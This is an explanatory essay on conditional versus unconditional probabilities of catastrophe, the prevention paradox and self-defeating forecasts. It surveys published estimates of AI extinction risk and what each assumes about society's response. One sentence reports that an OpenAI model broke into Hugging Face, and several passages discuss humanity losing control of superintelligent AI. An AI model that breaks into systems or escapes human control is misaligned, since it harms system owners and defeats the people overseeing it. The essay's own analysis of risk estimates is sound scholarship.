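# Conditional and Unconditional Probabilities of Catastrophe, and the Prevention Paradox in Warnings

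## What a stated chance of catastrophe takes for granted

A conditional probability is the chance of an event assuming that something else is true, such as the chance that a house burns down if nobody calls the fire brigade. The unconditional probability that the house burns down takes into account how likely someone is to call. Public warnings about pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) often include a probability, but speakers rarely say which kind it is. The two can differ several-fold, because people who learn of a danger tend to do something about it.

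The same tendency causes trouble afterwards. If a warning moves people to act and the disaster doesn't happen, people who look back at the alarming number may well conclude that the warner exaggerated. Many people now call this the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists had already given that name to something else.

An all-things-considered estimate is the chance a speaker would bet on after accounting for the response, meaning whatever society, governments or companies will do to reduce the danger, including what the warning itself prompts them to do. A conditional estimate is the chance of the outcome on a stated assumption, such as "if no government regulates AI". A business-as-usual estimate is a conditional estimate made on the assumption that nobody does more about the danger than they are doing already. It usually goes with the words "if nothing changes".

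Forecasters sometimes use the phrase "all things considered" to make a different distinction. They contrast it with a person's "independent impressions", which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, explains as what someone would believe without updating on other people's views. This section is about whose actions an estimate takes into account, not whose opinions.

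### One person, three honest figures

Write D for the disaster. The law of total probability joins the estimates:

P(D) = P(D given response) × P(response) + P(D given no response) × P(no response)

The left side is the all-things-considered estimate. On the right side, each conditional estimate is weighted by the chance that its assumption comes true, and the two weights add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person thinks a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody responds and a 5% chance if society responds, and that a response is 60% likely. Her overall probability of disaster is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.19, or 19%. Asked how likely the disaster is, she could honestly answer 40%, 19% or 5%, depending on what she assumes about the response. All three answers reflect the same beliefs, but a listener who heard only one might misunderstand how dangerous she thinks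 the situation is.

People can therefore disagree about the headline number while agreeing completely about the danger. Two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% without a response and 5% with one. If one thinks a response is 90% likely and the other only 20%, the first will give an overall chance of 8.5% and the second 33%. They could argue at length about the technology or the virus without discussing how far they trust other people to act, which is where they differ.

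Someone else may also arrive at 19% by believing that the chance is 20% without a response and 10% with one, and that a response has only one chance in ten of coming. This person thinks a response would halve the danger, whereas the first thinks it would remove seven-eighths of it. The all-things-considered figure doesn't show that difference, which matters in deciding whether acting is worthwhile.

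Responses come in degrees, and the formula can include any number of them, each with its own chance of disaster and its own weight. The result always lies between the lowest of those chances and the highest.

The phrase "if nobody responds" can mean two subtly different things. Strictly, the formula uses the chance of disaster in those futures in which society happens not to respond, but a person giving a warning usually means the chance of disaster if society, as it is, did nothing. These chances differ when people respond mainly to dangers that look bad. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be severe, with a 70% chance of disaster if nobody responds, or mild, with a 10% chance. Doing nothing then carries a 40% risk. Suppose also that society would respond to a severe danger 90% of the time and to a mild one only 30% of the time, which makes a response 60% likely overall, as before. The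 danger is then mild in seven out of eight futures without a response, and the chance of disaster in those without a response is only 17.5%.

A speaker who gave that 17.5% as the chance of catastrophe if society does nothing would mislead people, since the figure is low only because the alarming cases drew a response. The 40/19/5 example avoids this problem by assuming that society's reaction is not evidence of how severe the danger is, so both readings give 40%. Where the two differ, "if nothing changes" will mean the second, counterfactual reading. People need this reading to decide whether to act, but nobody can observe it once they have acted.

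A similar distinction matters when an estimate changes. Ord, revisiting the climate chapter of his own work, distinguishes two reasons why the risk from extreme warming now looks lower. People cut emissions below the business-as-usual path, which lowered the risk itself. Scientists also narrowed the plausible range of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide, which changed only what people knew about the risk. In the formula, P(D) can fall because a response is more likely or because the underlying danger is smaller, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

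### What "if nothing changes" can mean

Speakers can mean quite different things by "if nothing changes." The most drastic meaning is no response at all, where even the inspections, treaties and safety teams that exist today stop working. The person in the example might put the chance of disaster at 50% in that case.

Her 40% assumed the usual baseline, in which present efforts continue and nobody adds to them. This is business as usual in the strict sense, and it already includes a good deal of prevention, which is easy to forget when that prevention is dull and works.

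A campaign that tells supporters what will happen "if we don't act" may mean that humanity does nothing, or that the campaign does nothing while everyone else reacts as they otherwise would. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% with a response and 40% without one, and the campaign raises the chance of a response from 50% to 60%. Without the campaign, the chance of disaster is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 22.5%, against 19% with it. The campaign therefore lowers the chance of disaster by 3.5 percentage points, which may be a great deal for a catastrophe. A donor who credited the campaign with the whole drop from 40% to 5% would overestimate its effect tenfold.

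So the same beliefs give 50%, 40% or 22.5% for three situations that a hurried speaker could describe in the same three words.

Climate scientists have tried to define these terms, with mixed success. The glossary of the IPCC (2014), the United Nations' climate science panel, defines baseline scenarios as ones with no mitigation beyond the policies that governments have in force, have legislated or plan to adopt. It describes these scenarios as counterfactual constructions that are useful for comparison and "are not intended to be predictions of the future". But the same entry uses "no policy scenario" as a synonym, and a reader who takes that literally will think the numbers assume no climate policies at all, when they include existing and planned ones.

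The entry also notes that "business as usual" had fallen out of favour. The panel's next assessment defined the term again, and the *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (2023) from CPUC, California's utility regulator, reproduces that definition. It assumes no policies beyond those "currently in place", with social and economic development following recent trends. The 2014 wording includes plans that governments have announced but not yet adopted in the baseline, and the later wording apparently does not.

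The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a yearly comparison of climate promises with climate targets, projects 2.8°C of warming over this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their national pledges in full. Both are conditional estimates. An unconditional estimate would also require a judgement about how likely governments are to keep their pledges, go beyond them or repeal existing policies, which a climate model cannot supply. The current-policies projection also changes between editions, and was 3.1°C in the previous one. Because existing policies change, a warning about what will happen "if nothing changes" depends on when it was made.

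A stated chance may also depend on other assumptions. Someone who thinks that advanced AI has an even chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, can state the risk as 20%, assuming it arrives, or as 10% overall. Dates and definitions matter too, particularly for p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from "unaligned" AI within a hundred years at about one in ten, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI disaster and cannot determine which of them he counted.

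These ambiguities are serious, but careful wording can remove them. A forecaster can name a deadline without changing it, but announcing a chance of disaster can change how people respond and so change the chance itself. The forecaster then has to find a number that will still be right after everyone has heard it. The assumption about how people will respond is the only one that a warning routinely disturbs, so it is the subject here.

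### Two prevention paradoxes

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original prevention paradox in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), a paper on heart disease. He claimed that a measure that greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual". This is because many people at small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few people at high risk.

Rose took an illustration from a British heart-disease trial in which 4% of the men had a heart attack within five years. The risk was 22% for men who had both the known risk factors and signs of poor blood supply to the heart, but they made up only 2% of the men and had 12% of the heart attacks. Treating only that group could not have prevented the other 88%. If all the men had instead changed their diet, and this had halved the rate, two in every hundred would have avoided a heart attack over the five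 years and the other ninety-eight would have noticed no difference.

Nobody in this story makes a mistake, since a perfectly informed man could accept every figure and still see little benefit for himself. The popular sense of "prevention paradox" describes an error of hindsight, in which successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. From here on, "prevention paradox" has the popular sense, and "Rose's prevention paradox" means the epidemiological claim. Prevention researchers still use the term as Rose did, for example in the 2026 paper *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*.

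The two ideas overlap, which may explain how the name passed from one to the other. Rose observed that grateful patients are rare in preventive medicine because success is a "non-event". Simon Chapman, an Australian public-health scholar, treated that observation as the whole paradox. In *The paradox of prevention* he wrote that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", and in *The rule of rescue*, published in The Conversation, he traced the line to his 1996 article in the *British Medical Journal*.

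The worry is older than the phrase "prevention paradox". Britain began offering children free diphtheria vaccine in 1940. Cases fell from over 46,000 that year to 962 in 1950, and deaths fell from 2,480 to 49. According to *Vaccinating Britain* (2019), medical authorities were already asking whether parents would keep immunising children against a disease they no longer saw, and after a decade of progress, a sudden decline in immunisation in 1950 seemed to confirm their concern.

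In *Präventionsparadox*, a 2026 entry in the glossary of Germany's federal public-health institute, Franzkowiak describes how this happens with vaccines and notes that Rose used the term differently. As cases become rare, people forget what the illness looks like, and the vaccine's side effects begin to seem worse than the disease. Trust and uptake then fall. New outbreaks can follow, which may restore some willingness to vaccinate.

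COVID-19 brought the popular sense to a much wider public. On 16 March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a model of the epidemic under different policies. In the model, about half a million people in the United Kingdom would die if the virus spread unchecked, and demand for intensive-care beds would reach thirty times capacity. Even the best mix of milder measures would leave around 250,000 dead. Within days the government moved to stricter measures. Neil Ferguson, who led the study, then lowered his forecast of deaths, and sceptics claimed he had admitted a mistake.

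The philosopher Maarten Boudry discussed the episode that April in *A strange paradox*, published in The Conversation. Ferguson had explained that he lowered the forecast because of the new controls, and that his figure for an epidemic without them had not changed. In the formula, the response had gone from possible to actual, while the conditional estimate stayed the same. Boudry called such predictions self-defeating prophecies, and expected that the better a country contained the virus, the less it would learn.

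He granted that the Imperial figures might have been wrong because of a bad assumption or a modelling error. But he argued that the actual death toll could not show this, because the figures had to be compared with the deaths that would have occurred without the measures. By the same reasoning, a low death toll could not show that the figures had been right.

The German term soon spread beyond specialists. On 28 April 2020, Autenrieth (2020), a contributor to a teachers' forum, complained in *Wie geht ihr dem Corona-Virus entgegen?* that many people were falling for the *Präventionsparadox*: the better prevention works, the fewer people fall ill, and the more people think about its side effects, such as economic losses and restless children at home, instead of the disease. A single forum post doesn't show how common the term was. In Canada, *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention* in Maclean's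 used the English phrase more loosely, for various obstacles to prevention, including slow rewards and benefits that go to someone other than the person who paid.

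## What published estimates of AI catastrophe assume about our response

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but he didn't say what response from governments, companies or anyone else his estimate assumed.

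Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quoted Hubinger's post in full for the San Francisco news site SFist. But her opening sentence gave the figure as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", words that don't appear in the post. The closest Hubinger comes is saying that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track to". That describes the current state of the work and doesn't make the 10% conditional on the work failing.

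The added condition changes what the figure means. If proper safeguards are 50% likely over the decade and would cut the danger to 1%, then a 10% overall chance of catastrophe, as the post reads, implies a 19% chance without safeguards. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance without safeguards, as Maxwell had it, implies an overall chance of only 5.5%.

CBS News added no condition in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), but other outlets changed other parts of the claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted "within the next decade" correctly but then restated it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. She may have had Coxon's post in mind, since he wrote that people building AI think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, credited the 10% to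 Coxon in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*. Readers can catch a wrong date or name by looking at the post, but the added condition is harder to catch because it sounds like something Hubinger might well believe.

His sentence, read plainly, gives an all-things-considered estimate, but he may have been assuming that AI development stays on its present course. It isn't clear from the post which he meant.

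In the same week Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, made an explicitly conditional forecast. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expected humanity to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gave no number, though "expect" suggests a chance above one half. He also didn't say how likely he thinks it is that someone will build superintelligence that way, so his overall estimate of the risk could be much lower or much higher than Hubinger's. Suppose he puts the chance of losing control at 60% if superintelligence is built without more robust alignment. If there is a one in five chance that someone builds it that way, this adds 12 percentage points to the overall risk of losing control. If the chance is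 one in fifty, it adds about one point.

Axios also listed Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025 for things going "really, really badly". Neither estimate came with a condition, and Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes besides extinction.

### Toby Ord's two figures

Ord is one of the few people who gave both kinds of estimate and labelled them. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at one in six. He wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". Assuming business as usual would have made them substantially higher and, he thought, misleading.

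In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that one in six is "not a business as usual estimate". His best guess for business as usual was about one in three, for a century in which people go on mostly ignoring these risks while humanity's power grows. When Arden Koehler asked, he confirmed that this meant continuing roughly the present efforts, not making none. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where people will probably take one out and could take out both if they really tried.

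Anyone who holds both figures has also committed himself to a view about the response. Write r for the chance of a serious response and p for the risk that remains after one. Then

1/6 = r × p + (1 − r) × 1/3, so r = (1/6) ÷ (1/3 − p).

The remaining risk can't be less than zero, so r can't be less than one half. Someone who believes both of Ord's numbers must therefore think a serious response at least as likely as not. If it is only an even chance, it would have to remove the danger completely. If it is certain, it need only halve the danger. The image of one bullet probably coming out fits a likely response that does about half the job. (This treats the response as a single yes-or-no event that carries no evidence about how bad the danger is, which is a simplification.)

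In 2020, Ord expected people to react as AI and engineered pandemics came closer, because he thought there would be signs too plain to ignore and near misses that alerted people to the danger. By September 2026, Maxwell could list events of roughly this kind, including OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and a July letter in which more than 1,300 AI workers urged the US government to develop ways of slowing the technology down. Ord's estimate of one in six includes a forecast of how people would respond, so it needs revising in light of whether these events are the response he was counting on or fall well short of it.

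His one in ten for unaligned AI also takes our response into account. He got it by multiplying a 50% chance of advanced AI this century by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. He gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. His total risk doubles under business as usual, but doubling the AI figure to match would be guesswork, since people may respond more to some dangers than to others.

Two more details complicate comparisons with Hubinger. Ord dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which can come before anybody dies of it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he also said any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin is wider than the twofold gap between his totals. But this uncertainty means the true figure could be higher or lower than his estimate, whereas leaving out the response always raises the estimate.

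Ord admitted that business as usual is "quite hard to define", which is partly why he led with the other number.

### Rohin Shah and the meaning of "without intervention"

An estimate that is meant to assume no intervention can still assume a lot of it. *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) is the transcript of an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Shah was then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, and he now heads artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety work at Google DeepMind, as Wiblin notes in introducing a later interview with him. Asya Bergal, one of the AI Impacts interviewers, asked how confident he was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He answered 80 to 90%, said he worried that 90% was far too confident, and then said that it still felt more like 90%.

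So his chance of things going badly was about 10%. But "us" in the question meant only "current longtermists", according to the summary that AI Impacts published with the transcript. These are people who give great moral weight to the far future and, in this setting, work on AI risk because of it. The condition was that they made no additional intervention. Everyone else would still respond, and Shah expected that response to help a great deal. He thought AI systems would improve gradually enough for people to correct faults along the way, and that researchers would fix safety problems properly instead of patching over them. He also thought companies would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone.

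All of that is response, and the 10% already counts it. Shah's condition resembles that of the campaign in the earlier example, which stands still while the rest of society reacts. Ord's business as usual holds the whole world's level of concern roughly where it is. Somebody who set Ord's one in three beside Shah's one in ten, on the ground that both describe what happens "if we do nothing more", would be comparing figures with quite different people in the "we". (They also cover different dangers, since Ord's total includes pandemics and nuclear war.)

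Shah's optimism depended heavily on people having time to react. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, though he trusted that number even less than his others. This condition concerns the technology, but it matters largely because it would leave people no time to respond.

In a later online discussion he supposed that longtermists' work would halve the risk, which gave an unconditional estimate of 1 in 20, a number he called "very made up". He then grew more pessimistic about sudden jumps in capability and raised the conditional estimate by about five percentage points, to roughly 15%, and the unconditional one by about four, to roughly 9%. Few people in this debate have published both numbers and the assumption that connects them.

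Shah's figure also changed when it was reported. Bergal (2019), announcing the interview in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, gave a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". This version omits the word "longtermists", and "safe" covers more than Shah intended, since he was considering only the danger from AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. A reader pointed out the shifting descriptions in the comments on the announcement at LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Shah replied that the version about longtermists and extinction was the best one. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, because he might have said 80% or 95% on another day.

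### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%

Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has for some years put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 to 20%. An article in The Conversation reports this range for the next three decades, without stating a condition.

At a question-and-answer session in 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but he didn't usually give that number because other people thought the risk was lower. The 10 to 20% range was his attempt to take into account the opinions of everybody he knew. It is therefore what forecasters call an all-things-considered estimate, as opposed to an independent impression. Neither figure shows whether he expects governments and companies to act. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page of quotations that accompanies a 2025 book on AI extinction, gives only the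 higher figure.

His other remarks suggest that he thinks the danger depends on what people do. He told the same audience that humanity had a good chance of surviving and had better think very hard about how. Macao News reported in 2024 that the unregulated development of AI worried him more than the technology itself, and that he wanted governments to force the big companies to do much more safety research. A listener could reasonably take 10 to 20% as the risk without such rules, or just as reasonably as an estimate that Hinton has already lowered because he thinks the rules are fairly likely.

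In a 2025 copy of Wikipedia's list of such estimates, a footnote to one entry reads: "Conditional on A.I. not being 'strongly regulated', time frame of 30 years." The footnote doesn't name anyone, but Hinton is the most likely source because the time frame and the concern with regulation match his. The current list omits the footnote and labels Hinton's range "all-things-considered" and his higher figure "independent impression". These labels correctly show that the range takes other people's opinions into account and the higher figure doesn't, but Hinton hasn't said that the range also accounts for society's response.

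Hinton has lately sounded less committed to the number. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026).

### Other statements from the autumn of 2026

The title of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim of near certainty, conditional on somebody building superintelligence. In October 2026 an interviewer asked Soares whether humans might be gone in ten years. He replied, without stating a condition, that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", as Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports. The two statements are consistent if the second allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within ten years, either because it proves difficult or because governments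 forbid it. Soares did not say how much of that chance he attributes to a government ban, which is the only one of the two that counts as a response.

A footnote on the book's website calls giving a single probability "defeatist" and recommends giving several, one for each response that society might choose, because some people with a high p(doom) think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, while others think it could but won't. Few of the quotations above the footnote make clear which view the speaker holds. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, comes closest. He gave 50%, over no fixed period, and added "especially given the approach we are taking right now", which suggests that he was assuming business as usual, though he didn't say so explicitly. Christiano's figures there, from 2023, are a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built and a 46% chance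 that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then. He did not specify what people would have done to make the AI safe.

Later in October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. According to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he argued that the outcome would depend on how development proceeds, but he did not tie his estimate to any particular course of development. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% the same month, assuming someone creates superintelligence.

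The clearest statement about humanity's response came from an engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai. In September 2026, 15 put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, explaining that they expected humanity to always find ways to intervene. Someone who shares 15's view of the technology but has less faith in intervention would give a higher number, and would know that the disagreement was about intervention.

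### Surveys and forecasting panels

A survey collects many estimates at once, so its wording matters more than any one speaker's. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers several times. If Anyone Builds It reports that 48% of the 738 participants in the 2022 survey, all of whom had attended leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That phrase describes how bad the outcome would be, with extinction as only an example, but doesn't specify what people do to avoid it.

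In 2023 researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. The question specified an outcome and a deadline but not whether respondents should account for society's response.

Survey respondents may well have split on whether to assume business as usual. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people often take such estimates to mean the chance "if we just carry on as we are", whereas a probability with no condition normally means a best guess at what will happen. If a hundred researchers held identical beliefs, implying a 40% chance of catastrophe without a response and 19% overall, those who assumed business as usual would answer 40% and the rest 19%. The survey would then seem to show wide disagreement about AI among people who agree.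 The median would be 40% if 51 of them chose the first reading and 19% if 51 chose the second.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, notes on its list of estimates that the 2023 median ran from 5% to 10% depending on the design of the question. The phrasing alone could therefore double the answer, even without any mention of society's response. The list also includes results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its experts gave 3% for an existential catastrophe from AI and 12% for a lesser catastrophe. PauseAI lists both figures without any assumption about society's response.

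There is still good reason to read forecasters' numbers as all-things-considered estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on prediction Harford describes, asks forecasters to name a measurable event and a deadline so that someone can check the forecast afterwards. What people do about the danger in the meantime will affect the result, so forecasters who gave the odds for a world in which nobody reacted would lose points whenever people did react.

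The argument applies to the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. If the systems make the forecasts that scoring rewards, these low numbers already include some confidence that people will intervene, so they don't show what would happen if everybody relaxed on hearing them. Scoring gives a much weaker incentive for accuracy about extinction itself, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

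In the table, "not stated" means that the speaker gave the figure without stating an assumption about the response, though they may have had one in mind.

| Speaker | Figure | Date | Stated assumption about the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10%: AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | No number; expects permanent loss of control | September 2026 | Someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment |
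| Paul Christiano | 20%: most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 | Not stated |
| Toby Ord | 1 in 6: existential catastrophe from any cause this century | 2020 | Counts a serious response |
| Toby Ord | About 1 in 3: the same | 2020 | Business as usual |
| Toby Ord | 1 in 10: existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years | 2020 | Counts a serious response |
| Rohin Shah | About 10%: things go badly with AI that pursues its own goals | 2019 | No additional work by longtermists; others still correct faults |
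| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20%: extinction within three decades | 2024 | Not stated; counts other people's opinions |
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50%: existential threat | 2024 | Not stated; his own view only |
| Dario Amodei | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Not stated |
| 15 | Below 1%: extinction from AI by 2100 | September 2026 | Counts human intervention |
| Nate Soares | More than 50%: humanity does not have a decade | October 2026 | Not stated |
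| Alex Turner | 1 in 3: AI kills humanity within ten years | October 2026 | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50%: doom, if someone creates superintelligence | October 2026 | Not stated |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4%: extinction or similar within a hundred years | 2023 | Not stated |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 3%: existential catastrophe from AI | By 2024 | Not stated |
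| AI forecasters, Automatic AI Risks Outlook | Below 5%: AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | 2026 | Not stated |

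## How a warning changes the chance it states

If the people who build and regulate AI took Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" seriously, they might slow the work down or spend more on making it safe, and the chance of catastrophe would then be lower than his estimate. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, whereas a public prediction about people becomes part of the situation it describes.

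Merton used an invented bank to illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, until a rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, but he set it aside as outside his subject.

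He had described it before, in a 1936 essay on the unintended consequences of action. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry that summarises the essay, gives the example of early twentieth-century warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation. The warnings helped prompt the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely.

Sociologists have since paid little attention to the opposite case, the self-defeating prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, noted this neglect but left the case out of his own chapter for lack of space. One of his points still applies to it. He argues that a prophecy counts as self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, as when depositors think that their bank failed because it was insolvent and don't see that their own withdrawals emptied it. The prevention paradox is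 the matching mistake about a self-defeating warning, in which people think the warning was wrong and don't see that their response to it prevented the harm. Merton complained that a false prophet can cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning, while a warner whose audience listened can seem to have been wrong.

### When a public forecast can still come true

If announcing a forecast changes the outcome, perhaps nobody can make a correct public forecast of human affairs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces this problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. Friedrich Hayek discussed it in 1944, and Herbert Simon said he had learned of it from Hayek.

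Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) concluded that a public forecast can change what people do and still turn out to be right. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity, which depends on how much suppliers produce and so on the price they expect. Simon considered election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog.

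Suppose a forecaster announces a chance p, and let R(p) be the chance of the event once people have heard the announcement and reacted. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R, and a forecast that announces it is self-consistent.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of recent research on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, presents Simon's argument as a drawing. The announced chance runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows the chance that results from people's reaction to each announcement. It can't start below the diagonal, because no chance is less than zero, and it can't end above the diagonal, because no chance is more than one. If the line has no breaks,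 it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecaster can announce the chance at that point knowing it will still be correct after people react. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which the 1954 papers relied, extends the argument to many forecasts made at once.

So the important condition is continuity, meaning that a small change in the announced chance never makes the resulting chance jump. When a warning prompts prevention, a higher announced chance leads to a lower resulting chance, so the line slopes downwards and can meet the rising diagonal, where the two chances are equal, only once. In Merton's bank the line slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal several times, in which case "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" could each be correct if announced.

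### A society that reacts by degrees

Return to the person who puts the chance of disaster at 40% without a response and 5% with one. Suppose that the probability of a response equals the figure she announces, so that announcing 10% makes a response 10% likely and announcing 90% makes it 90% likely. The chance of disaster after she announces p is then

R(p) = 0.05 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.40 − 0.35p.

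If she announces 40%, her estimate of the chance of disaster if nobody acts, the chance falls to 26%. If she then corrects the figure to 26% and people act on the new figure, they relax a little and the chance rises to 30.9%. Announcing 30.9% brings it to about 29.2%, and announcing 29.2% brings it to about 29.8%. The corrections shrink each time, and the figures settle where p = 0.40 − 0.35p. This gives p = 0.40/1.35, or about 29.6%, the only figure that stays accurate after people hear it and react.

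Disaster is less likely after she announces 40% than after she announces the correct figure, 29.6%. Someone who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right therefore has a reason to overstate the chance.

The forecaster must also know how people will react before she can find a figure that stays correct once announced. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs every equation in the model, including the one for how far suppliers believe the forecast. The correct figure depends on that degree of belief, and the forecaster may never find it even though it exists. In the example, suppose people take her only half as seriously, so that announcing 30% makes a response 15% likely. The self-consistent figure is then about 34%. If she misjudges her credibility and announces 29.6%,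 the chance of disaster is 34.8%.

According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild showed in 1964 that in one standard model of farm prices, an imperfect public forecast can keep the price from ever reaching equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

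Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about audiences with plenty of "hermits", his name for people who contribute to a common good when they expect others not to. "Trackers" contribute when they expect others to do the same. In his model, everyone revises these expectations after each forecasting error. With enough hermits, the situation settles down, and a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. This fits traffic, where drivers avoid the road they expect others to take and can learn from yesterday's jam. But people facing a one-off catastrophe have no earlier errors to learn from, and the audience for a warning may contain many trackers, who will do more if they think others are already acting.

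### When no single figure is right

A forecaster who needs to know exactly how people will react has more difficulty if they react sharply. Suppose nobody responds to an announcement of 15% or less, everybody responds to 25% or more, and in between the probability of a response rises steadily from zero to one. The reaction is still continuous, so a correct figure exists, at about 20.6%. But if she rounds it down to 20%, the chance of disaster is 22.5%, and if she rounds it up to 21%, the chance is 19%. Repeatedly revising the announcement no longer leads her to the correct figure either. After announcing 20% she would revise it to 22.5%, then to 13.75%, then to 40%, and after that her announcements would alternate between 5% and 40% for ever.

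Suppose society reacts as sharply as possible, responding fully whenever the announced figure exceeds 20% and otherwise doing nothing. The chance of disaster is then 40% if she announces 20% or less, and 5% if she announces more. Since these are the only possible results, only an announcement of 40% or 5% could come true. But announcing 40% lowers the chance to 5%, and announcing 5% leaves it at 40%, so no announcement is accurate. In Simon's drawing, the line jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

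She can still make a correct prediction privately. If she announced 25% but sealed a note with "5%" written on it in an envelope, the note would be correct as long as nobody read it in time to relax their precautions. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones for this reason. They concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events lie in making a good private prediction, but in the threshold case the private prediction is easy and a correct public one is impossible.

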